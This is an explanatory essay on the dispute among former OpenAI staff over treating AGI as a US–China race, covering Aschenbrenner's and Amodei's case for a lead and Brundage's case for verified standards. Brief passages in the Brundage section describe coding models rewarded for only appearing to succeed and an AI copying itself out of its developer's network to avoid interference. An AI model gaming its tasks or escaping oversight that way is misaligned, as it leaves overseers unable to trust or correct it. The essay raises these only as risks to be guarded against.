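# Former AI lab staff against treating AGI as a race between the United States and China

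## The former staff, the essays they answer and the terms of the dispute

Several former OpenAI employees argue that the United States should not treat the development of artificial general intelligence as a race to beat China. They think a race would tempt both countries to neglect safety, and that the country that got there first would still face most of the danger. Other former OpenAI employees believe that whoever leads in AI will be able to dictate to everyone else, and that an authoritarian state must not be the leader. They therefore argue that the United States and its allies need a commanding lead and should use it to set terms.

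Nearly everyone on both sides of the dispute expected, when they wrote, that AI would overtake people at most intellectual work within years rather than generations, and they all think it could go catastrophically wrong. They disagree about what a government that shared these beliefs should do about China.

### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, though definitions vary. OpenAI defines it as a highly autonomous system that does better than humans at most economically valuable work. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection that the research organisation RAND produced with the University of Pennsylvania, each contributor chose their own definition. Most had in mind a system that performs a wide range of valuable tasks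 at or above human level, with some autonomy.

Miles Brundage, one of the critics of racing, distrusts the term "AGI." In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* (2024), he complained that it suggests a single threshold, whereas he sees a gradual rise in capability. In his 2025 chapter for the RAND collection, he did not rely on the term and instead forecast that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. His objection matters to the dispute over racing because a gradual rise in capability does not supply the finish line that a race needs.

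Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly every intellectual task. Fortune (2024) defined it more strictly, as systems more capable than all of humanity's intelligence combined. An intelligence explosion is the very fast progress that might follow once AI systems do most AI research, with each generation helping to design a better one sooner than people could. If that happened, a lead of a few months might grow into a gap that no rival could close, which is a large part of why people think being first matters so much.

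Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI. American companies such as Nvidia, working with TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML in the Netherlands, produce most of the advanced chips. Because so few companies supply these chips, governments can count and withhold them much more easily than ideas or talent. Export controls, the American and allied limits on selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, depend on this, as do many proposals for checking that a country is keeping an AI agreement. People who want American dominance and people who want a deal with China therefore both ask governments to keep track of chips.

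Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model. Training a leading model costs a great deal, but the result is a file, and anyone who copies the file has the model. A country's lead therefore depends on how well its companies protect these files, which worries both camps.

### Five people from one company

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research. OpenAI (2020) announced his departure on 29 December 2020. He then co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and became its chief executive. He is the only one of the five who left to run a competing laboratory.

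Leopold Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI's superalignment team in 2023 to work on ways of controlling AI far smarter than any human. OpenAI fired him about a year later, in April 2024, officially for leaking internal information. Aschenbrenner attributes the firing to a memo he wrote warning that the company's security could not stop foreign actors from stealing its model weights (Goldman, 2025, *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy...*). OpenAI denies that his security concerns led to the firing. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay, and launched a hedge fund that buys shares in companies likely to profit from AI. By October 2025 the fund managed more than $1.5 billion.

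Brundage had worked at OpenAI for over six years, first as a research scientist on policy, then as head of policy research, and finally as senior adviser for "AGI readiness", meaning how prepared the company and the world were for increasingly capable systems. When he left, he said neither was ready. He announced his departure on 23 October 2024 and left two days later, Fortune (2024) reported. He wanted more freedom to publish, and he thought people were right to be suspicious of policy ideas from companies with money at stake.

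Steven Adler worked at OpenAI for four years, leading safety research and programmes for product launches, and most recently was a researcher on Brundage's AGI readiness team. He left in late 2024 and announced his departure in a post on 27 January 2025, where he wrote that "an AGI race is a very risky gamble, with huge downside". *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reported the post the next day. Adler argued that no laboratory had solved alignment, the problem of keeping an AI system working towards human goals, and that the faster everyone raced, the less likely anyone was to solve it in time. He described the laboratories as stuck in a bad equilibrium. Even a company that wants to be careful speeds up because others can cut corners to catch up, and no company can get out of this alone.

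On the same Monday, American investors were alarmed by a cheap and capable model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would bring forward some of the company's releases in response. This was the pressure Adler had in mind, although releasing earlier does not necessarily mean taking less care.

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned in April 2024. He attributed his resignation to "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI", according to Gizmodo. TIME reported that he also refused to sign a clause forbidding him to disparage the company, even though refusing put about $2 million of his equity at risk. He now heads the AI Futures Project, a small research group that writes detailed scenarios of how AI might develop.

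These five disagree, so having worked at OpenAI cannot settle the question. Their experience is good evidence on some matters, such as how much testing a company does before a release or how well it guards its weights. It is much weaker evidence of what the Chinese government intends or whether inspectors could catch a hidden data centre, and much of the dispute depends on such questions. Even on the state of the technology, the insider's advantage may be slight. Brundage wrote in 2024 that there was no large gap between what the laboratories had and what the public could use.

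All five also have a stake in the dispute. Amodei sells AI, Aschenbrenner's investors gain if the building boom continues, and the three critics have built careers on warning about AI. Brundage and Adler came from the same team, and Adler commented on a draft of Brundage's departure post, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent judgements would be.

### The order of publication

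The main texts appeared over about two years.

- June 2024: Aschenbrenner publishes *Situational Awareness*.
- October 2024: Amodei publishes *Machines of Loving Grace*, which includes a plan for a coalition of democracies to take and hold the lead.
- 23 October 2024: Brundage announces that he is leaving OpenAI and objects to racing against autocracies.
- 27 January 2025: Adler makes his departure public and calls the race a gamble.
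- 3 April 2025: Kokotajlo and his group publish *AI 2027*, a forecast in the form of a story, in which American and Chinese developers race towards superintelligence.
- 23 April 2025: Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, urge the Trump administration to seek an AI deal with China.
- 22 May 2025: Adler publishes *"Contain and verify" is the real endgame of US-China AI competition*.
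- September 2025: Brundage's chapter, "Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster", appears in the RAND collection.
- 9 July 2026: Kokotajlo's group publishes *AI 2040: Plan A*, with a call for what Axios' *First look* (2026) quoted as a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China.

### Who is answering whom

Most of the essays in this list do not reply to earlier ones. In his departure post, published the same month as Amodei's essay, Brundage rejects the idea that democracies should race autocracies, but he attributes the idea only to "some". His September 2025 chapter is about competition in general, between companies as well as countries, and mentions neither Amodei nor Aschenbrenner.

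The exception is the April 2025 article, in which Brundage and Werner name Amodei, Brundage's former co-author at OpenAI, as an advocate of a "unipolar" outcome, in which the United States alone has very advanced AI. They reject this outcome briefly, mainly because they think it is unachievable, since China has the engineers and will eventually get the computing power. One could accept this and still want the United States to stay as far ahead as it can for as long as it can. Brundage and Werner themselves want it to keep competing vigorously.

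Adler's May 2025 essay, subtitled "The competition isn't a race; it's something much harder," argues against the assumption that the contest ends when one country gets to AGI. His criticism applies to Aschenbrenner and Amodei only to the extent that they make this assumption, which has to be checked against what they wrote.

Kokotajlo's answer is a rival plan. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement describes Plan A as a recommendation and not a prediction. In its story, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote a little of the text, explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the group meant it as a minimum standard for other plans. When a politician proposes gutting safety rules to compete with China, voters can ask where that policy leads and whether the result is any better than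 Plan A's. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor; he wants technological growth without the risks of rushing it.

Replies that go through the dominance essays claim by claim come mainly from people who never worked at OpenAI. Gideon Futerman, who writes on existential risk, answered Aschenbrenner in July 2024. He drew on a 2023 dissertation by Nathan Sears, who had examined ten issues that might count as threats to all of humanity, from atomic energy to the ozone hole. Sears found that states tended to fail to deal with such threats when the great powers treated them as matters of national survival instead. Futerman argued that Aschenbrenner was encouraging the same treatment of AI and so helping to create the race he claimed only to describe. He also objected that Aschenbrenner had dismissed a pause in development with hardly an argument. The history suggests that the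 framing contributed to these failures but cannot prove it, since governments may have talked about national survival because they were already bitter rivals.

The physicist Max Tegmark also attacked Amodei's plan directly. In *The Hopium Wars* he called it a "suicide race" that both sides lose if either finishes, arguing that people are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon cites Aschenbrenner, but Brundage does not. Fearon counts Aschenbrenner among the writers who liken AGI to the nuclear revolution, and disputes the comparison.

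No comparable reply to Aschenbrenner by another former OpenAI employee stands out. His old colleagues have mostly commented briefly and anonymously to reporters. Goldman found some who thought he was gifted at packaging ideas already common inside the labs, and some safety researchers who felt he had sold out. One source told her that many people "agree with Leopold's arguments, but disapprove of stoking the U.S.-China race". Aschenbrenner would probably find that position odd, since he thinks the arguments lead directly to the race.

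## The case for winning: Aschenbrenner, Amodei and the national-security argument

Aschenbrenner gets from fast AI progress to a race with China in a few steps. He sets most of them out in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, and they go roughly like this:

1. Whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage.
2. China can compete, by building on a huge scale and by stealing what it does not invent.
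3. A dictatorship that had superintelligence might last for ever.
4. Superintelligence will be hard to control, and only a country with a comfortable lead can afford to slow down and do it properly.
5. A treaty between countries that are nearly level will not hold, because each could gain too much by cheating.

Aschenbrenner concluded that the United States and its allies must win by a good margin, and he expected the race to reach a critical point soon. In his summary of *Situational Awareness*, he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and said that hundreds of millions of copies of it could then do a decade's research on AI algorithms in a year or less. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, took his AGI to mean AI that can automate complex knowledge work at or above the human level, and objected that the date rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny.

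### A decisive military lead

Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, yet a US-led coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. *Situational Awareness* attributes the difference to guided weapons, better sensors and early stealth aircraft, which together amounted to a technological lead of 20 or 30 years.

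Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could open a gap like that in one to three years. Billions of automated scientists and engineers would get through decades of military research, and robot factories would build the resulting weapons in enormous numbers. If the intelligence explosion is fast enough, he thinks a lead of a few months might be enough. He expects the advantage to extend even to nuclear weapons, because better sensors could find submarines, tiny drones could sabotage launchers, and missile defences could stop the remaining missiles.

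The Gulf War shows how much a lead of 20 or 30 years in military technology matters. It cannot show that a two-year lead in AI would produce a military lead that large, and much of the argument depends on that claim. A country would still have to test new weapons, build them and train soldiers to use them. Aschenbrenner concedes that such frictions, and unknown scientific limits, could slow things down. He replies that a country needs only much better weapons than its enemy has to win a war, not godlike ones.

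### Building and stealing

In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought the export controls had made many people complacent about China. Chinese factories could already make 7-nanometre chips. That process was behind the most advanced, but Nvidia had used it for the A100, a leading AI chip a few years earlier. He estimated that Huawei's equivalent delivered a third to a half as much performance for the money. He thought China could pay the difference, since chips are only part of the cost of a data centre. He expected electricity to be the harder constraint. The largest cluster he foresaw would need about 100 gigawatts, and in the previous decade China had added generating capacity roughly equal to the United States' total.

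Aschenbrenner credited better algorithms with at least half of AI progress. American labs were well ahead in algorithms, and he thought their lead might soon be equivalent to having a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times bigger. He expected China to steal this advantage. In his chapter on security, *Lock Down the Labs*, he complained that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with hardly any background checks. Google DeepMind had rated its own security at level 0 on a scale where level 4 might just withstand a determined great power. He most feared that China would steal the weights of an AI that could do AI research. China could then start its own intelligence explosion even if it had been far behind, and it might take fewer precautions.

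Aschenbrenner thinks laboratories neglect security because a company that slows down by 10 per cent falls behind its competitors, which is also why Adler thinks they neglect safety. Aschenbrenner would rather American research ran at 90 per cent of its speed than have China copy all of it, and he thinks only the government can provide protection strong enough to stop a state.

### A dictatorship without an end

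Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police, who can refuse orders or join a rebellion. Aschenbrenner argues that robot forces would do neither and that AI could examine every citizen for signs of disloyalty, which together would remove the usual ways dictatorships end. He prefers democracy because it lets people find out that they were wrong and change course. He says he does not know what the right values are, and he does not assume that they are American ones.

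Aschenbrenner admits in *Situational Awareness* that he does not know what the Chinese Communist Party intends. He cites its record, including the mass detention of Uyghurs and the suppression of Hong Kong, as a reason not to rely on its restraint. That is reasonable when the disaster might be irreversible, although the systems he describes would serve any government that controlled them. He recognizes that the American government could be tempted to abuse that power, but trusts the Constitution to restrain it.

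### The healthy lead and the problem of breakout

Aschenbrenner agrees with the critics of racing that a close race would be extremely dangerous, but his remedy is a larger American lead. Nobody knows how to control AI systems much smarter than people, so during an intelligence explosion a developer might have to stop for six months, or move much of its compute from making AI more capable to making it safe. A country could do this with a two-year lead, but with only two months it would be too frightened of its rival to try.

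However, a lead only helps safety if the leader uses it to slow down for safety work. Someone has to decide when to do that on ambiguous evidence, perhaps while intelligence agencies are reporting that China has stolen the weights and is catching up. Aschenbrenner imagines this situation in *IV. The Project*, his chapter on the government's role, and says he is not confident that a government would handle it well, though he thinks competing start-ups would do worse.

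The alternative is for both countries to slow down together, but Aschenbrenner calls the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful". He argues that a government that took AI seriously enough to fear it would also understand how much it could gain by winning. *Situational Awareness* explains why this makes an agreement unstable by comparing two kinds of nuclear disarmament. The arms control of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each. If one had cheated and built more, the other could still have destroyed it, so cheating gained very little. In a world with no nuclear weapons, however, the first country to build a few could threaten everyone.

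Aschenbrenner thinks an agreement to hold back AI would be unstable, like a world without nuclear weapons. If a few months' lead is decisive, a country that secretly starts a crash programme could win everything, so each side would be tempted to break the agreement, partly because it expected the other to. This argument depends on his claim about military advantage. If a lead of a few months were worth little, a country would gain little by cheating and the other side would have time to respond. He also assumes that a country could hide such a programme for long enough, which depends on how well compliance can be verified.

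### What he would offer China

Aschenbrenner does want an agreement with China eventually. He would offer China and other adversaries a deal once it is clear that the United States will win. America would guarantee not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. *Situational Awareness* adds a promise not to use superintelligence offensively against countries that accept. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects and accept safety commitments and limits on technology with military uses. His models are Atoms for Peace, the American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology, and the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons.

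The offer is in some tension with his fear of permanent dictatorship, since a guarantee of non-interference would leave the Communist Party in charge of China. He seems to accept this to avoid a war. He thinks that without the offer, a China that knew it was losing might attack American data centres before it was too late.

### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Amodei reaches a similar conclusion in a milder tone. He prefers the term "powerful AI" to AGI, and uses it to mean a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies. Most of *Machines of Loving Grace* is about the good such systems could do. He expects them to help cure diseases more or less regardless of who governs, but he sees no strong reason to think they will give democracy an advantage, because surveillance and propaganda are so useful to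 autocrats.

Amodei proposes an "entente strategy", which he calls a current guess. A coalition of democracies would secure the supply chain for AI, scale up quickly, and delay its adversaries by keeping chips and chipmaking equipment from them. It would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and would offer the benefits of AI to any country that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until they were better off giving up the competition. Amodei hopes this could lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and liberal democracy seemed to have won.

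*Counter considerations on AI arms races* compares his phrase with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage", which Bostrom defined as an advantage big enough for complete world domination. Military superiority is a more modest aim, but a coalition strong enough to make every rival stop competing would come close to having that advantage.

### Export controls after DeepSeek

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, written in January 2025, Amodei disputed the claim that DeepSeek's models proved the export controls had failed. He estimated that DeepSeek had nearly matched American models seven to ten months older, at a much lower cost. The cost of reaching a given level of ability was already falling about fourfold a year, so this was roughly in line with the trend. He added that cheaper training does not lead companies to buy fewer chips, because they spend the savings on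 training better models.

Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and thought building it would take millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 of the relevant chips, worth around $1 billion. Smugglers can hide purchases on that scale, but he doubted they could hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. Well-enforced controls could therefore still keep China from getting the millions of chips it would need.

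If China got the chips despite export controls, the world would be "bipolar", with powerful AI in both countries. Amodei did not expect this balance to be stable, because China could direct more of its talent and money to military uses and might pull ahead from parity. If China did not get the chips, the world would be "unipolar" for a time, and the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one by using AI to build better AI. He said he wanted China to share in the medical and scientific benefits and only wanted to prevent its military dominance. The controls also handicap Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so he had a commercial interest in the conclusion.

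Amodei had warned for years about racing, and Jordan Schneider of ChinaTalk asked him how he reconciled this with his support for export controls. Amodei answered that the two "aren't really opposed". He said he was still worried about a race, particularly one between equally matched countries.

### Amodei's position in 2026

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that stopping the technology, or even slowing it substantially, was "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, and he did not see how anyone could persuade them to stop. He proposed denying autocracies chips to hold them back for a few years, so that the democracies could "spend" that time building AI more carefully. That month the Trump administration was moving to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. In an interview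 reported in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'* (2026), Amodei compared this to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, said the company wanted a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. The paper warned that in a neck-and-neck race companies would release models sooner, with less testing, and governments would hesitate to pass safety rules. It also cautioned against the word "race", for the reason Adler had given a year earlier, so the two camps no longer disagree on this point.

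On 12 September Amodei published an essay arguing that the AI industry must slow itself down. He also asked Washington to keep chips from China and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. Beijing criticised the plan, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*.

Amodei went further in a post on 6 December, writing that the American industry should not pause alone but should join a global pause that included China. AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does too* (2026) quoted him as saying that the chances of China agreeing were "very low", "but we should try". Betz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, reported that the pause would also have to be verifiable. According to 정 (2026), in *美만 AI 개발 멈춰선 안 돼"⋯앤트로픽, 中 포함 국제공조 강조*, Amodei expected chip controls,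 tighter security at laboratories and a crackdown on Chinese companies that train on the answers of American models to gain at least one or two years for safety work. He also thought the Chinese government might slow down of its own accord, because AI could threaten the Party's rule.

This is a real move towards the critics, who had been asking for an attempt at an agreement while he was calling one hopeless. A sceptic could say that promising to stop is easy when he does not expect anyone to meet his condition. But 정 reports that Anthropic had recently delayed training a model by at least six weeks and had introduced a 14-day wait after developing its next generation of models. These delays are short compared with the years he wants to gain, but the company does give something up by accepting them.

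### Where the two of them differ

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner calls it "insane" to think that the American government will let a start-up build superintelligence. He expects the leading laboratories to merge, more or less voluntarily, into a national effort he calls The Project, with a few hundred core researchers at a secure site. The companies might work with the Pentagon roughly as Boeing does. He presents this mainly as a prediction, but he also defends it, arguing that nobody would let a chief executive command a nuclear arsenal and that superintelligence is a weapon of that kind.

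Amodei, who runs one of the companies that The Project would absorb, wants companies to go on building AI, under common laws and in close cooperation with democratic governments. He is more afraid than Aschenbrenner of what those governments might do. When he ranked the actors who might use AI to seize power, he put the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies second and AI companies fourth. He would forbid democratic governments to use AI for mass surveillance or mass propaganda at home, and he worries that a handful of people could control an army of drones.

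Aschenbrenner doubts that regulation will keep AI safe, because he thinks it would be too slow for an intelligence explosion. He wants a government with a long lead to make the hard decisions as they come. Amodei would start by requiring companies to disclose what they know about the risks, then add stricter laws as the evidence of danger grew.

Although Aschenbrenner is the more hawkish of the two, he would offer to leave the Chinese government alone in return for its cooperation. Amodei's entente is partly meant to spread democracy, and he hoped that superior AI would let democracies get uncensored information past autocrats and help dissidents organise. Beijing might well find Aschenbrenner's terms easier to accept. But Aschenbrenner would make his offer only once America was sure to win, whereas Amodei has been willing since December 2026 to agree to a pause before anyone has won.

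Aschenbrenner and Amodei both think racing is dangerous. *Situational Awareness* warns that a narrow victory in a close race would probably be pyrrhic. Amodei writes that taking time to build AI carefully is "in genuine tension" with keeping democracies ahead. They accept the danger because they believe losing to an authoritarian government would be worse.

Their dispute with the critics is therefore about how much hard competition lowers the chance of authoritarian dominance, how much it raises the chance of a catastrophe for everyone, and how bad each would be. If neither country could control what it built at racing speed, winning would be worth very little, since the winner would suffer the same disaster as the loser. But Aschenbrenner's case would be strong if an extra year or two would probably be enough to make AI safe and a lead was the only way to get that time. He does not estimate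 any of these probabilities in his chapter on China.

### How Aschenbrenner's forecasts have fared

Aschenbrenner attached dates to many of his claims, and some of those dates have passed. In June 2024 he predicted in *Situational Awareness* that American laboratories would leak key AGI breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and the public evidence does not settle whether he was right. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure a national AI effort, states that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated all the leading American laboratories. This is an assessment rather than a documented theft, though successful spying leaves little public evidence.

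American companies openly complain about distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. Anthropic says Chinese laboratories have done this on a large scale through thousands of fraudulent accounts. Distillation helps them catch up, but it differs from the theft of secret methods that Aschenbrenner predicted. Copying also does not explain all of their progress. Even Amodei, whose company competes with DeepSeek, credited its engineers with "genuine and impressive innovations".

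He overestimated China's chipmaking, at least so far. He saw a very reasonable chance that China would make 7-nanometre chips at scale within a few years, and thought it might outbuild the United States on the biggest clusters. Anthropic cites an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's plans in which Huawei produces only 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic lobbies for tighter export controls, so it has an interest in evidence that they work. But executives at Chinese laboratories also complain of a chip shortage, and the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on American chips in South-East Asia.

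Aschenbrenner expected a few American laboratories to pull far ahead of everyone else if they kept their secrets, with open models, whose weights anyone can download, trailing by a couple of years. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), a partly AI-written review from June 2026, names his prediction that open models would fade as his clearest miss. In May Anthropic said only that American systems were estimated to be at least several months ahead of Chinese ones. His condition about secrets makes the forecast hard to refute, because he can always blame a narrow gap on leaks. But even if leaks explain the gap, the strategy needs a lead of about two years, which the United States did not have.

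He also expected China's leaders to take AGI seriously as the technology advanced. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners a model called Mythos Preview, which could find and combine software flaws by itself. In response, a Chinese security analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun. However, one analyst's alarm doesn't show that China has begun a national crash programme. A commenter on *How did Leopold do?* (2026), a largely Claude-written review of the forecasts, pointed out that Beijing had been discouraging imports of Nvidia's chips to build up Huawei, which would be an odd policy for a government rushing to build AGI.

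Aschenbrenner forecast a sombre mood in Washington around 2026 or 2027 and a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. *America's Superintelligence Project* notes that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI". Yet Bloomberg Government reported in January 2026 that the administration had decided to relax the ban on chip sales, which is hard to reconcile with a belief that the free world's survival depends on its lead. The forecast still has until 2028 to come true. Anthropic did not look like part of a secret national project in December 2026, since 정's article on Amodei's post carried a photograph of him speaking at a Nasdaq listing ceremony.

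## Miles Brundage: unlimited competition leads to cut corners and crises

Brundage had been arguing for cooperation for more than two years when Amodei decided in December 2026 that an agreement with China was worth attempting. He makes his fullest case in "Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster", his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He thinks competition in AI has many benefits, and he objects only to "unbridled" competition, meaning competition without common rules.

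### From fast progress to cut corners

Brundage expects AI to keep improving quickly because of how developers now train it. Over the past decade, they found that training large neural networks with huge amounts of data and compute works better than programming human knowledge into a machine. The computer scientist Richard Sutton called this the "bitter lesson", because it makes many of his colleagues' ingenious ideas obsolete. More recently, developers have added reinforcement learning, in which a model that has learned language from the internet practises hard problems by trial and error. Brundage thinks this could take AI well past human ability wherever the model can be told whether it succeeded. This happened in the board game Go, where the program AlphaGo overtook the best human players.

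The same methods make AI hard to control. Nobody can read all the training data, researchers struggle to explain what goes on inside the models, and trial and error can reward a model for only appearing to succeed. Some coding models, for example, produce solutions that users are likely to accept but that don't solve the problem. Developers could once argue that their models were safe because they weren't capable enough to do much harm. Brundage expected that argument to stop holding soon, after which safety would depend on how good the safeguards were.

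Brundage spends little time on the claim that being first is an advantage. He assumes that the most powerful companies and governments see AI as essential to their future and will compete for it. Safety work takes time, so a developer that skips some of it gains on its rivals. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all stated in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if others did. Brundage had written in his 2024 departure post that companies can't tell how careful their competitors are, so they assume the worst and cut corners themselves.

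This argument has a gap when applied to countries. A government that expected to lose control of its own AI would have a good reason to slow down regardless of what its rivals did, since it would suffer the disaster too. It would keep racing only if it underestimated the danger, expected others to bear most of the harm, or believed a rival would build the dangerous system anyway. Brundage partly accepts this, writing that countries have a "higher-level incentive" to escape the spiral together but perceive it poorly. So much of his task is to persuade governments that the danger is real, and he can't do that by describing their incentives.

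### Four kinds of crisis

Brundage assumes that private companies will stay at the forefront of AI, with growing help from their governments, and that armies will buy their models. Procurement rules and caution may delay military use, but he thinks armies will automate more and more of warfare anyway, because none of them can risk being much slower than its enemies. He expects at least one of four kinds of crisis to follow.

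He calls one of them a flash war, after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour as automated trading programs reacted to one another. In a flash war, one country's automated system responds to what looks like a threat, the other country's system responds to that, and the fighting escalates before any leader understands what is happening. Officers who approve whatever an AI recommends could produce the same result. Leaders in earlier crises had at least a little time to talk and think, but a flash war might move too fast even for hotlines. Unlike the stock exchanges, which could cancel some of the flash crash trades, leaders could not undo a missile strike. Brundage saw no public evidence that governments had done much to prepare.

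In a preemptive war, one country would attack another to stop it from getting an AI capability that the attacker found intolerable, such as the power to disable the attacker's nuclear weapons. Brundage thinks the Cold War is a poor guide to this risk because the superpowers had years to work out deterrence and get used to talking to each other, whereas the balance in AI might change within weeks or months.

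Brundage also fears that terrorists, criminals or even individuals could use AI to carry out a catastrophic biological attack or cyberattack. They have usually lacked a state's staff and laboratories, but a capable model could make up for much of that. A model that is "good enough" to design a new pathogen, even if it isn't the best in the world, will probably reach many people before effective safeguards do. The political scientist James Fearon, who doubts most claims about AGI's military power, agrees in the same volume that this is among the most serious dangers.

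The remaining crisis is loss of control. Brundage says it is getting easier to build AI that knows what people want, but making it care is harder. Even an AI with a harmless-sounding goal, such as advancing mathematics, might copy itself out of its developer's network so that nobody could interfere with its work.

Racing towards AGI does not contribute equally to all four. A flash war requires only weapons that react quickly to each other, and countries could build those with AI far weaker than AGI. They could also make a flash war less likely without slowing AI research, by keeping people in charge of decisions to use force. Terrorists can use any capable model that gets out, whether or not a race produced it, although a race probably gets it to them sooner.

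Winning the race would not remove these two dangers either, unless the winner could disarm its rivals and keep capable models away from everyone else. Aschenbrenner might answer that a decisive lead would make both possible. But a merely comfortable American lead would not be enough, because China would still have automated weapons.

### Whether speed is the problem

Another contributor to the volume, the political scientist Sarah Kreps, thinks a faster race might be safer. She argues that states blunder into wars mainly because they misjudge their rivals' capabilities and intentions. The dangerous time would then be the period before AGI arrives, when nobody knows how close anyone else is, and getting through it quickly would help. Once AGI existed, governments could use it to predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or a troop movement.

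Kreps assumes that governments can follow one another's progress, for example through published test results and the size of their computing clusters. The volume's editors ask whether competition would make that openness less likely, and it probably would.

Companies and governments in a race have a strong incentive to hide their best work. Kreps concedes that China might see an advantage in secrecy. She would rely on tracking compute and auditing hardware, which is close to what Brundage proposes. They disagree most about when AGI will arrive. She assumes full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so the period of confusion she wants to shorten is far longer than the one he expects.

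### Standards that both countries might accept

Brundage wants governments to agree on baseline standards, check that everyone follows them, and give everyone a reason to take part. He thinks the cost would be trivial compared with what companies are spending to build AI. He sees common ground between the United States and China in three areas.

One area where the United States and China could agree is human oversight. They can disagree about which tasks to hand over to AI and still agree that nobody should lose control of it altogether, since one country's loss of control wouldn't benefit the other. A modest precedent is the November 2024 agreement between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons.

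Another is information security, where Brundage suggests a minimum level of protection for perhaps the five to ten most capable AI projects in the world, to keep their models away from terrorists and smaller states. He compares this to nuclear command systems. The US government can imagine a few situations where it would want to break into China's systems, but it generally prefers them to be secure, and the Chinese government presumably feels the same about America's.

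The comparison is weaker than it looks, because tampering with a rival's nuclear controls might cause an accidental launch, while stealing its model weights gives the thief a valuable model. If Aschenbrenner is right about Chinese espionage, Beijing would have to give up one of its best ways of catching up. Brundage admits that both countries will sometimes want to hack each other. His best reply is that really secure chips may be so hard to design that the two countries must either test designs openly or both remain exposed.

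The last area is weapons knowledge, where Brundage would extend the rules against spreading chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons to cover what AI models tell their users. He doesn't think this can work forever, because widely available models will eventually have this knowledge, but he wants to give societies time to protect themselves. Before releasing an open model, a developer would have to assess how much it would add to the harm people could already do. The developer of a closed model might have to give notice before releasing it unless testers found that extracting a dangerous capability from the model cost more than creating that capability by other means.

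He acknowledges that the Soviet Union blatantly violated the Biological Weapons Convention, but he thinks the norm slowed the spread of such weapons to smaller states and groups. China might also find limits on open models harder to accept than the United States would. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, four of the six most-used models on the platform OpenRouter in April 2026 were Chinese, partly because developers wanted capable open models.

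### Inspectors who assume that everyone cheats

Standards are of little use if each country suspects the other of ignoring them. Brundage proposes inspections modelled on those for nuclear and chemical weapons, focused on compute because large clusters of advanced chips are hard to hide. He also helped write *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025), a report on how states could check compliance with international AI agreements. He then founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes as an attempt to set standards for AI audits.

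AVERI's approach starts with companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), to which Adler and Werner also contributed, defines four levels of audit. At the lowest level, auditors typically spend a few weeks testing one system and largely trust what the company tells them. At the highest, they assume that a rich and determined organisation is trying to deceive them. Several independent teams would make unannounced inspections, take apart sample chips to look for tampering, and offer bounties to employees who reported hidden compute.

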